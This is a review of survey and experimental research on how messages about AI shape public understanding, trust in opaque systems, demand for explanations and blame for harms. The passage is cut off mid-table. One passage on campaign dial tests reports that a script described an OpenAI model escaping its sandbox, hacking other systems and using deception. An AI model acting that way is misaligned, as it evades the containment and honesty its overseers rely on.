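Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute ran three online survey experiments with a total of 7,867 US adults. Each person either read one short message, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, or went straight to the questions. The experiments tested 32 messages in total, so each group had roughly 225 people. The survey company Dynata recruited participants from panels whose members earn rewards such as airline miles. Quotas kept the sample close to the population on traits such as age, income, education and party, but people who join survey panels may still differ from other people in other ways, such as how comfortable they are with technology.

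Many of the messages defined AI as a process "used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data." Some added that it lacks human "awareness or consciousness." A message about human involvement said that "behind every AI process, there is a team of humans," and listed the people who choose and clean the data, design and test the system, and use its results. Others used the metaphor that society's biases are "echoed" or "amplified" in AI results.

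The researchers averaged the answers on each topic into a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. The table shows what the main scales measured and whether the institute's charts include results for them.

| Scale | Example | Results in the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions about AI | Agreeing that "AI does not need human input" | Yes |
| Bias in AI | Agreeing that "algorithms can't be biased" | Yes |
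| Policy support | Supporting a law that makes companies check their AI products for bias every year | No |
| Collective efficacy | Being confident that society can reduce bias in AI | No |
| Importance of the issue | Caring about a candidate's position on regulating AI | No |

The institute says the surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023. It also says that discussion groups from August 2023 helped it choose the survey messages, so at least one of these dates must be wrong. If the survey dates are right, people gave most or all of the answers before chatbots were part of everyday life.

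### Small changes in understanding

The charts in the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement cover seven of the 32 messages. They label differences from the group that read nothing as percentages, but these are probably points on the 100-point scale.

| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0 and −3.2 |
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | +2.8 to +7.2 |
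| Humans, or human biases, are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4 and −6.2 |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8 |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5 |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0 |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6 |

Five of these 12 results were statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). Four met only a looser threshold (p < 0.10), which the institute calls marginal, and three met neither. The version of the echo metaphor about power had a detectable effect, but the plain version did not. For amplification, the drop in the belief that AI is unbiased was significant, and the rise in the belief that it causes harm was marginally significant. Only one of the two messages about human involvement had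 a significant effect.

Some of these results could easily be due to chance. With 32 messages and at least five scales, the researchers could make 160 comparisons or more, and about eight would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance even if no message had any effect. The supplement describes no correction for multiple comparisons. All 12 published changes go in the direction the institute hoped for, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the institute had published the rest.

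The changes are also small considering what people had just read. After spending 30 seconds with a message about the team of humans behind every AI process, people only had to remember it to disagree that AI can do without humans, yet the average moved by about 4 to 6 points out of 100. Many people may have skimmed the message or already known that humans build AI, but it is hard to tell because the charts don't include the control group's average. Everyone answered right after reading, so the surveys also can't show whether the new understanding lasted a week.

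The tests also cannot isolate the effect of explanation. The message about human involvement also calls for new policies and denies that AI is conscious. The echo and amplification messages both explain where bias originates, but no group read that explanation without a metaphor, so, as in the first crime experiments, we can't tell what the metaphor added. The institute recommends combining the echo metaphor with the idea of power. The gap between 1.8 and 6.5 points makes this look sensible, but the institute compared each version with the control group, not with the other version.

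The evidence for the basic definition of AI is weaker. In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI before and after reading one of five definitions. Their answers became more accurate on average, and 21 percent said their understanding of AI had changed. But everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. The FrameWorks Institute acknowledges that a definition alone did not seem enough to make people understand that AI can be biased.

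### Does explanation make people less fatalistic?

The strongest claims about policy and fatalism are in *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, a toolkit for campaigners that the FrameWorks Institute published in August 2026. According to the toolkit, separating AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear," and presenting AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation and oversight. It gives no figures for either claim.

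The surveys could have provided some evidence. The later waves asked about support for ten policies, including letting people sue companies whose AI causes harm, requiring independent audits of training data, and creating a federal commission to regulate AI. They also included 12 statements about efficacy, four each on whether the government, corporations and society as a whole can or will reduce bias in AI. But the FrameWorks Institute has published no survey results on policy support or efficacy. The unpublished results may include some successes, but an organization that advises campaigners would have had a strong reason to publish a clear rise in support for regulation.

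If the researchers did find nothing, that would not prove much either, because the groups were small. The smallest difference between two groups that would pass the usual threshold is roughly

smallest significant difference = 1.96 × s × √(2 / n)

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of people in each group. With 225 people per group and an assumed standard deviation of 20 points, this comes to 3.7 points. In the experiments on particular harms, reading bad news about AI raised support for regulation by about 3 percent of the scale. FrameWorks' surveys would miss an effect of that size about two times in three.

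The efficacy statements also cover only part of fatalism, because each one is about bias. A person might be confident that society can make hiring software fairer and still believe that nobody can stop companies from building machines that escape human control.

The claim about fatalism therefore rests on conversations the FrameWorks Institute held in six discussion groups, with 36 people in total, and two rounds of 50 short interviews. In the groups, participants who had read the definition began to talk about AI as something that needs people. The institute writes that this "seemed to give" them a sense that humans could decide how best to use it. Some had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over, and they were "seemingly reassured" to learn that it isn't conscious.

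These hedges are appropriate because the institute doesn't report how many people changed their minds, and no comparable group talked about AI without reading the message. Participants may also have repeated the message's ideas back to a researcher who had just shown it to them. Only the August 2024 round of interviews, one of two, used texts that deny AI is conscious. Those texts also discussed corporate power, bias or human rights and ended with a call to action. Any part of them could have changed how people talked.

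People can also feel reassured without believing that action is worthwhile. Someone who stops worrying about a machine takeover may still think that large companies will do whatever they like with AI. Messages about power could even encourage that belief. Two of the institute's survey messages described the system as "rigged" in favor of the wealthy or of big corporations, though both then called on people to change it. The institute hasn't published efficacy scores for the people who read these two messages, which would be especially useful.

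### Should an explanation calm fears of losing control?

FrameWorks wants people to see AI as a technology that humans control, which is arguably only partly true. Developers choose the training data, test the model and decide when to release it, but as Amodei admits, they can't fully explain its answers. Human involvement at every stage shows that people are responsible for AI, but not that they understand it or can reliably control it. One tested message also said that humans are needed to interpret AI results and apply them in the real world. This describes AI agents poorly, because they can act on a result before anyone has looked at it.

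There is a political objection too. In the German and American surveys, people who feared uncontrollable AI or expected serious harm from it tended to want stricter measures. If their fears cause that preference, a message that calms those fears could weaken demand for oversight.

The FrameWorks Institute deliberately calms these fears, arguing that people can focus on what they can change about AI once their existential fears are in the background. It also thinks that seeing AI as humanity's opponent keeps people from understanding how AI reproduces human bias, for example when police use old arrest records to decide where to patrol and so return to neighborhoods that were already over-policed. In the discussion groups, examples like this shifted the conversation from AI as an existential threat to preventing harm. According to the toolkit, people who think of AI as having human-like intelligence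 are more likely to accept harm as inevitable and to assume that nobody can intervene.

The institute concedes that its definition of AI leaves out technical detail. It also warns that describing AI as a data process without human failings could strengthen the belief that AI is objective and free of errors, a belief it set out to correct. Its solution is to mention human involvement and biased data in the same message.

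There is some evidence against the argument about crowding out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. The review notes that such stories might still influence what institutions fund and regulate. The toolkit's advice to avoid metaphors in which AI "thinks" or "decides" may matter less than it seems, since Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording had modest effects at most.

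The argument about fatalism is harder to judge because there is little evidence for it. It is plausible that some people who picture an unstoppable machine stop looking for solutions. But campaigners don't have to choose between saying that humans are in control and saying that nobody is. They could say that a company decided to release a system it can't fully explain, which acknowledges both the human decision and the opacity. None of the 32 messages did this.

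### Campaigns that begin with harm

Other campaign researchers recommend starting with familiar problems, but mainly because they think talk of extinction fails to motivate people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. According to the post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a randomized trial by the Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults also found that extinction was the least mobilizing subject.

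The American test ranked messages against each other, so one had to come last even if all were persuasive. Because it had no control group, it can't show that a message about extinction reduces support for rules. The researchers also wanted to mobilize the public in favor of AI regulation, and none of their six themes was about understanding AI. Their focus groups complicate the advice to talk about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

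*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes a way to make catastrophic risk more persuasive. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Engagious ran one round in July and another in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The argument that worked with all of these groups started with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved to a recent incident, possible catastrophes and finally specific rules. These rules included tests by the federal government, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

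The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the researchers replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Many participants were horrified, and risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real.

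The published findings include no line about developers not understanding their own systems. The incident comes closest, but it is about a model that got out, and people can follow it without knowing whether its makers could explain its behavior. In Slovic's terms, it adds more to dread than to the unknown. Campaigners who use it also go against FrameWorks' advice, because they are telling people that humans do not always control AI.

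The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. Engagious gives no scores or group sizes, and the August script had other changes. It included an acknowledgment that the risks sound like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. The researchers were also looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and they tested an optimistic script as the opposition's case.

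Participants in July supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This partly supports FrameWorks, since it suggests that calming people's worst fears need not reduce support for moderate rules. Calming those fears could still reduce support for stricter measures, such as bans. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation," and some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

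*UK Compass*, a British report, gives another reason to be specific. It used dial tests to compare five policy messages, and the highest-scoring ones named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages that named nobody and had no concrete plan scored well while people were listening, but their support fell sharply once people reflected on them. The statement that nobody understands AI, on its own, has none of the three elements. If the British result applies to warnings as well as hopeful messages, a campaigner would do better to say which company released the system, what went wrong and what the law should require.

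### A black-box argument in a small poll

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll that tested a black-box argument. About 500 Americans said how likely they thought very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, then read one of 11 arguments and answered again. One argument, the control, said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

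Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out the black-box argument in four steps:

1. People have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works.
2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting random ones until they behave as desired, so nobody understands the mechanisms that result.
3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted consequences.
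4. If the systems are powerful, those consequences could be catastrophic.

The black-box argument and the control were among the weakest at raising people's estimates of the risk. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised them the most. Across the whole poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

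With roughly 45 people per argument, the ranking is very uncertain. The argument about music ranked third most "compelling," which suggests that many people were not answering carefully. An appeal to expert opinion did worst, which seems to fit the failure of the executives' warnings with conservatives in July. But the appeal gave 5 percent as an example of the experts' estimates, when people's own estimates already averaged 24 percent, and one reader commented that the figure may have pulled them down. AI Impacts describes the poll as "small and scrappy," and it included no questions about regulation. Its results provide no evidence that people find AI much more dangerous after reading why nobody understands it.

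### Stories and expert information for legislators

Campaigners also need to persuade legislators, who might be expected to want technical information more than stories. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff tested this with a field experiment in late 2021. With an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar. Some received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received factual information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank. Half the emails emphasized economic and international competition, and the other half ethics and social effects.

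The researchers counted how many legislators clicked on a link to the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34 percent higher with a story and 28 percent higher with expert information, and the two worked about equally well. The economic and ethical emphases also worked about equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI responded more.

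The story about Williams describes who was harmed and how, without explaining how facial recognition compares two faces. Campaigners do not seem to need to explain how AI works to get a legislator's attention. It is unclear whether they need to do so to win a vote, because Schiff and Schiff measured clicks and attendance, and a legislator may open a link about AI in order to argue against regulating it.

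## Experiments on trust in opaque and explained decisions

Campaign messages describe AI in general, but patients and job applicants have to deal with particular systems. To study how people judge such systems, researchers describe one that can or cannot explain its decisions and ask people whether they would want it, use it or trust it. People can then weigh opacity against the system's other features. The most important of these is accuracy, because simple models that people can follow sometimes make more mistakes than complex models that nobody can follow.

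These experiments differ in two ways from a test of how people respond when AI is described as a black box. Participants learn that one system gives no reasons for its decisions, rather than that nobody understands AI. Researchers also usually measure trust or acceptance rather than demand for oversight.

### How much people value an explanation

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) report seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 real uses of AI, such as reviewing parole cases and organizing photos. They rated how important it was for each system to be explainable "even if it performs accurately." On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for parole, 3 for political news and 2 for photos. People gave similar ratings whether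 the AI made the decision itself or only advised a person.

Two larger samples, matched to the American and British populations in age, sex and ethnicity, rated the importance of explanations at 3.70 and 3.68 on average, where 3 meant "moderately important." In both countries, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. In another study, Americans rated how important explanations were for systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average was at least 3.72 at every level.

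People answering these questions did not have to give up any accuracy to get an explanation. Nussberger and her coauthors therefore gave people a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI to the reverse. People chose a position for each of five decisions, including who gets a flu vaccine and who gets a job. The researchers varied the stakes (a mild or a deadly flu) and the scarcity (plenty of vaccine or very little).

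On average, people moved the slider toward accuracy. They moved it further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, even though these conditions had made explanations seem more important when people rated explanations alone. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, where a plus sign means people put more weight on explanation.

| What people judged | Participants | Effect of high stakes | Effect of scarcity |
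|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of an explanation, rated alone | 84 | +0.33 | +0.19 |
| Explanation against accuracy, with each person seeing every version | 112 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Explanation against accuracy, with each person seeing one version | 1,344 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

The last row shows a reversal, but the researchers call these effects extremely small. The overall preference for accuracy was also mild, with the average position in both slider experiments only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. This is surprising, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" would be useless. Either many people wanted a compromise or strong opinions on both sides canceled out. The instructions may also have favored accuracy, because they defined it as making fewer mistakes but mentioned no such practical benefit when defining explainability.

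### Why medicine is different

Preferences also depend on what the system is for. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people, about two-thirds of them British, to choose an AI system on behalf of an organization. They could choose a fully transparent system that was right in 75 percent of cases, a partly transparent one that was right in 85 percent, or an opaque one that was right in 95 percent. Depending on the group, the system would diagnose an eye disease, screen job applicants, predict who would repay a loan or select offenders for a rehabilitation program.

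*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries held in February 2019. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear expert evidence and discuss it before giving an opinion. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors could choose a system that gave a full explanation but was less accurate than human experts, one that gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the experts, or one that gave no explanation but was more accurate than the experts.

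The table shows the percentage choosing each system. The figures for the online study are estimates from its published regression, averaged over the other conditions.

| Study and use | Most accurate, no explanation | Middle option | Least accurate, full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juries: diagnosing a stroke | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| Juries: matching kidneys to patients | 92 | 6 | 3 |
| Juries: recruitment | 25 | 56 | 19 |
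| Juries: criminal justice | 22 | 36 | 42 |
| Online: medicine | 43 | 33 | 24 |
| Online: hiring | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| Online: credit | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| Online: criminal justice | 31 | 34 | 35 |

Both studies found the strongest preference for accuracy in medicine, but the difference between fields was much larger in the juries. This may be because the jurors knew how each system compared with human experts, so in the stroke scenario a full explanation meant accepting worse diagnoses than people already get. The online participants were told only that all three systems were on the market and in use. The jurors also had five days to think, while the online study took about seven minutes. With only 36 jurors, though, the exact percentages are unreliable. In the recruitment scenario, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, but the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three.

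The jurors' reasons suggest that they treated medicine differently because they were thinking about what someone could do with an explanation. High stakes can't explain the difference, because a criminal justice decision can also change a person's life. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won." Another recalled evidence that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors made the diagnosis. Jurors who favored explanations said these could help people improve their prospects and help humans find and correct bias in a system. An explanation is less useful to a stroke patient, who mainly needs the right treatment, than to a rejected job applicant, who can use it to prepare better or to challenge the decision.

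Accuracy is also easier to judge in medicine than in hiring. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with later tests, but an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. People may therefore have more confidence in an accuracy figure for a stroke scanner than in one for a hiring system.

The field and the other conditions in the online experiment together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in choices. People who enjoy exploring how technology works tended to choose transparency, and people who generally trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy. Hunsicker and colleagues also described the same performance to some people as an accuracy rate and to others as an error rate. The wording didn't reliably change which system people chose, but those who read about accuracy trusted their chosen system 0.18 points more on a five-point scale.

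### Understanding doctors and understanding algorithms

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) argues that people resist medical AI partly because it seems like a black box and partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. In one experiment, people rated their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer, before and after trying to explain it. Trying to explain something often exposes gaps in a person's knowledge, and here it lowered the ratings more for the doctor than for the algorithm.

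In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in criminal justice, hiring and radiology. In one experiment, people rated their understanding of how a radiologist finds arthritis in joint scans at 4.17 out of 7, compared with 3.23 for an algorithm. After they tried to write out the steps, the ratings fell to 3.11 and 2.72, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

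The researchers think people assume an expert reasons much as they would themselves. To test this, they told some people that even amateurs could judge well whether an offender would commit another crime, and told others that amateurs were very bad at it. The first group felt they understood a judge's decision better than the second group did (4.64 against 3.76). The two groups rated their understanding of an algorithm's decision almost identically (3.96 against 3.99), so confidence in their own judgment increased only their sense of understanding the human judge.

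People also demand more openness from algorithms. In three experiments with about 200 Americans each, participants rated how far a decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed it. They answered on a seven-point scale, with higher scores meaning a stronger demand.

| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.17 | 5.79 | 0.59 |
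| Screening job applicants | 4.73 | 5.66 | 0.73 |
| Diagnosing illness from scans | 5.43 | 5.77 | 0.36 |

This is a limited double standard. Every average for human decision-makers is above the midpoint of 4, so people also wanted judges, recruiters and radiologists to explain their decisions.

It can also be reasonable to ask more of algorithms than of human experts. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, points out that judges have passed through years of competitive selection, which is some evidence of good judgment. Young adds that a solid track record would ease concerns about an algorithm in the same way, and that clear evidence of greater accuracy would help persuade a skeptical public. Scale is another reason, since a flawed hiring model can make the same mistake with every applicant at every company that uses it.

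If people trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones because they overestimate how well they understand humans, correcting that mistake should narrow the gap in trust. In another experiment by Bonezzi and colleagues, 300 people imagined that a company had rejected them after a recorded video interview. On a seven-point scale, they trusted a recruiter's decision more than an algorithm's (4.05 against 2.88). A third group first wrote about how they differed from a recruiter, which made them feel that they understood recruiters less, and their trust in the recruiter was 3.63. The exercise closed about a third of the gap by lowering trust in the human. Defending AI by saying that people are black boxes too might also lower trust in people.

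Cadario and his coauthors instead made the algorithm seem easier to understand. Cadario (2020) gives detailed results from an earlier version of the research. Some people saw a diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm checks a mole. In the algorithm's diagram, the patient takes a photo and the software compares it with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. After seeing the diagrams, people no longer reliably felt they understood the doctor better than the algorithm.

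Willingness to use the algorithm rose from 4.61 to 5.31 out of 7 in one experiment, matching willingness to use the doctor. In another, it rose from 4.66 to 5.49, but people still preferred the doctor by 0.58 points, down from 1.08, so the feeling of not understanding the algorithm explained only part of their preference.

The researchers also bought Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. One version said the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the other said it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and color. Google displayed the ads 14,013 times, and the click rate was 3.29 percent for the first version and 6.36 percent for the second. Clicking on an ad is very different from relying on a diagnosis, and the second ad may have sounded more professional. But this is rare evidence of an effect on what people do outside a survey.

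The diagram describes what the software does in general, not why it flagged a particular mole. Its viewers may have replaced an illusion of understanding doctors with a milder illusion of understanding algorithms. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, by Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, reports that even "the mere prospect of an explanation" can make people think they understand an algorithm.

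### When explanations increase trust

Explanations usually increase acceptance, but not by much. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi's *Explaining Algorithms* (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. Each person evaluated six systems, in fields such as finance, health and employment. Some people read only a neutral description, and others also read a non-technical explanation of how the system works. The explanation modestly increased people's willingness to let the systems make decisions, mainly by making their attitudes more favorable. Concerns remained, especially about privacy.

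The effect can depend on whether people like the result. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people taking an online course in which students graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders, and each student received one of three messages:

- the grade, with a sentence saying that it came from other students
- the grade and a short account of how the algorithm had corrected for bias and accuracy
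- the grade, the same account, and the original grades with the adjustments to them

The students then answered questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Students counted as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

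| What students saw | Disappointed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, method and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When students saw only the grade, those disappointed by it trusted the system much less than the others did. The short account removed this difference, but the additional figures brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the figures may have confused students or drawn their attention back to a result they thought unfair.

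This experiment is weak evidence that too much transparency destroys trust, though people often cite it for that idea, because its six groups had only about 20 people each. The increase from 3.02 to 3.72 could, on its own, be due to chance, and part of the gap closed because the other students' trust was lower. Besides describing a method, the short account told disappointed students that the system had already corrected for harsh graders, which is a reassurance about fairness. An equally clear explanation of an unfair method might have made them angrier.

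Government officials can publish an algorithm so that outsiders can examine it, or they can tell people the reasons for a decision. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested these separately in experiments about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Giving reasons had a stronger effect on trust than giving access to the algorithm. Reasons also partly increased trust in the human official, although the effects were not consistent across the two cases.

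Publishing code does little for people who can't read it, as Burrell's distinction between secrecy and a lack of expertise would suggest. Access may still matter, because people might trust a system more if they know experts can inspect it. *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the research in a different cultural setting. According to the entry on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in FORRT's atlas of replications, it confirmed that reasons increase trust but found that access is also important.

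Other work suggests that people want both an explanation for a decision and someone accountable for it. In two survey experiments, Li and Sun (2025, *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?*) found that accountability had a stronger influence than access. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* describes three experiments with 1,135 people in China. Accountability mattered most when an AI decision caused people a loss. When the outcome was good for them, they cared more about how effective the system was. Similarly, the explanation in Kizilcec's study seemed to help only students with a disappointing grade.

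### Explanations and wrong answers

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* tested a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. In the first of two experiments, with 717 people, every kind of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. If every kind of explanation increases trust, people are probably not using the explanations to check whether the advice is good.

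A more transparent model can make errors harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants saw either the inner workings of a model or only a black box. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do. They did not follow its predictions more closely, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them. *Will Algorithms Blind People* (2020), an experiment on government decisions, found that even experienced participants missed some of an algorithm's mistakes, and that being able to understand and trace a decision was not enough to prevent wrong ones.

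Chatbots, which these experiments did not involve, can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer, and the justification need not describe the calculation that produced the answer. A reader who assumes that it does would trust the answer for a bad reason. General knowledge of how the technology works may be a safer basis for judging answers. In the video experiments by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched an account of how language models produce text were less likely to follow a chatbot's self-contradictory answers.

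If describing an AI system as a black box lowers people's trust in it, that is not always harmful. Hearing that nobody can fully explain the system may help people use it better if it makes them check its answers, but it hurts them if it makes them reject accurate advice. A survey that measures only trust can't distinguish these outcomes. To do that, researchers would have to show people both right and wrong answers and count how often they accept each.

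### Wanting an explanation and paying for it

People clearly want explanations when these are free. Whether they would give up accuracy for them depends on how researchers ask. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* used conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 Germans, on the grounds that people can't report accurately how much they value each feature of a product. Participants made ten choices between algorithms for predicting burglaries, or in some groups skin cancer. The algorithms differed in transparency, in whether the people they affect had helped to design them, and in effectiveness, which the researchers defined as the true positive rate:

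true positive rate = real cases that the algorithm identifies / all real cases

People gave up both transparency and public involvement for small gains in effectiveness, even in policing. The researchers conclude that citizens are unlikely to demand accountable algorithms. However, effectiveness was measured by the true positive rate, which leaves out false alarms. An algorithm that sent police to every street would get a perfect score for predicting burglaries. Someone who understood this might want to know more about how an algorithm worked before choosing it for its higher score.

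In the other experiments, people gave up considerable accuracy for explanations. In the study by Hunsicker and colleagues, more than half of the people choosing a medical system, and about 70 percent of those choosing one for hiring or credit, turned down the most accurate option. Each of them accepted at least 10 more errors in every 100 cases in return for some transparency. About three-quarters of the jurors also turned down the most accurate system in the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios. The German result therefore doesn't show that people are insincere when they say they want explanations.

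All of these choices were hypothetical, and people made them without knowing how the system would treat them. Someone choosing in advance may reasonably prefer the system with the fewest errors, since it offers the best chance of a correct decision. After a refusal, the same person needs to understand that decision and perhaps contest it, and the system's overall accuracy helps little with either. Explanations and accountability seem to matter most to people with bad outcomes, so choices made in advance probably understate their value to those people.

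Wanting an explanation is different from being willing to give up accuracy for one, and this also affects how to read polls. A question about whether companies should have to explain their AI's decisions measures only what people want, and support would probably fall if respondents were told that explanations would make medical diagnoses less accurate. Similarly, a speaker who describes an AI system as a black box and says only that nobody understands it mentions a drawback without giving listeners a reason to accept it, such as that the system outperforms doctors.

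Nussberger and her coauthors note that making a model explainable only sometimes reduces its accuracy. Where a simple, explainable model would do just as well, people who hear that accuracy requires opacity could give up an explanation without gaining any accuracy.

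## Experiments on who is blamed when an opaque system does harm

An organization whose AI system has harmed someone may say that the algorithm made the decision and nobody knows why, much as the British prime minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" for disputed exam grades in 2020. Experiments give only limited support to critics' worry that this excuse lets people escape blame. People are often a little less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and they blame a user less if the AI agent, rather than the user, chose the harmful act. In the most direct test, however, blame was about the same whether or not the system explained its decision.

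### Why opacity might excuse people

People usually count as responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have known it might happen. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn and act on their own can undermine both conditions, creating a "responsibility gap". *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the argument: makers cannot fully predict what such a machine will do, and operators cannot fully control it, so there may be nobody it is fair to blame when it does harm.

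Some scholars argue that even a complicated algorithm is a tool, so the people who build and use it remain responsible. Others suggest that someone can accept responsibility in advance, as some makers of self-driving cars have done. A few would hold the machine itself responsible, although it cannot suffer punishment. If the first view is right, ignorance of how a system works is a weak excuse, since a bank that cannot explain its loan model, for example, knew that when it started using the model.

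The responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, but the blame may fall on someone else. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an accident who takes the blame despite having had little control, much as part of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, give the example of a passenger who yells at the employee beside an airline's check-in kiosk because the airline has canceled a flight.

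Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, argue that the way people talk about AI protects its creators. Researchers and journalists often describe deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, as both mysterious and extraordinarily accurate. In one of their examples, a 2018 study used photographs from a dating site to predict sexual orientation. Its model was right for 81 percent of men and 71 percent of women, while human judges were right for 61 and 54 percent. The researchers could not fully explain the result and suggested that faces contain more information than the human brain can interpret. According to Campolo and Crawford, accuracy figures like these take the place of an explanation and discourage people from asking whether anyone should build such a system. Its creators can then ask "how could we have known?" if it later does harm.

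This analysis covers what experts and journalists say and does not test how audiences respond. Some listeners might respond to the creators' question by asking why they released something they did not understand.

 

Making AI systems explain their decisions might not close the responsibility gap. Lima and colleagues argue that people may see a system that gives reasons as an agent that acts on reasons, and therefore blame it. An explanation might also suggest that the people affected by a decision had some control over it, which would make them convenient scapegoats.

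An opaque AI system differs from a human decision-maker in several ways at once. It is a machine, people may describe it as acting like a person, and it may give no reasons. Most experiments on blame vary whether the decision-maker is a machine or how independent it seems, but not how opaque it is.

### A machine in place of a person

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight experiments inspired by a hiring algorithm that Amazon developed and then scrapped. The algorithm had marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain." Participants read that either an algorithm or a human recruiter had discriminated against women. The table shows average answers from three of the experiments.

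| Participants | What they judged | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage (1 to 7) | 6.60 | 6.16 |
| 783 Americans and Canadians, in four groups | Outrage (1 to 7) | 5.85 | 5.52 |
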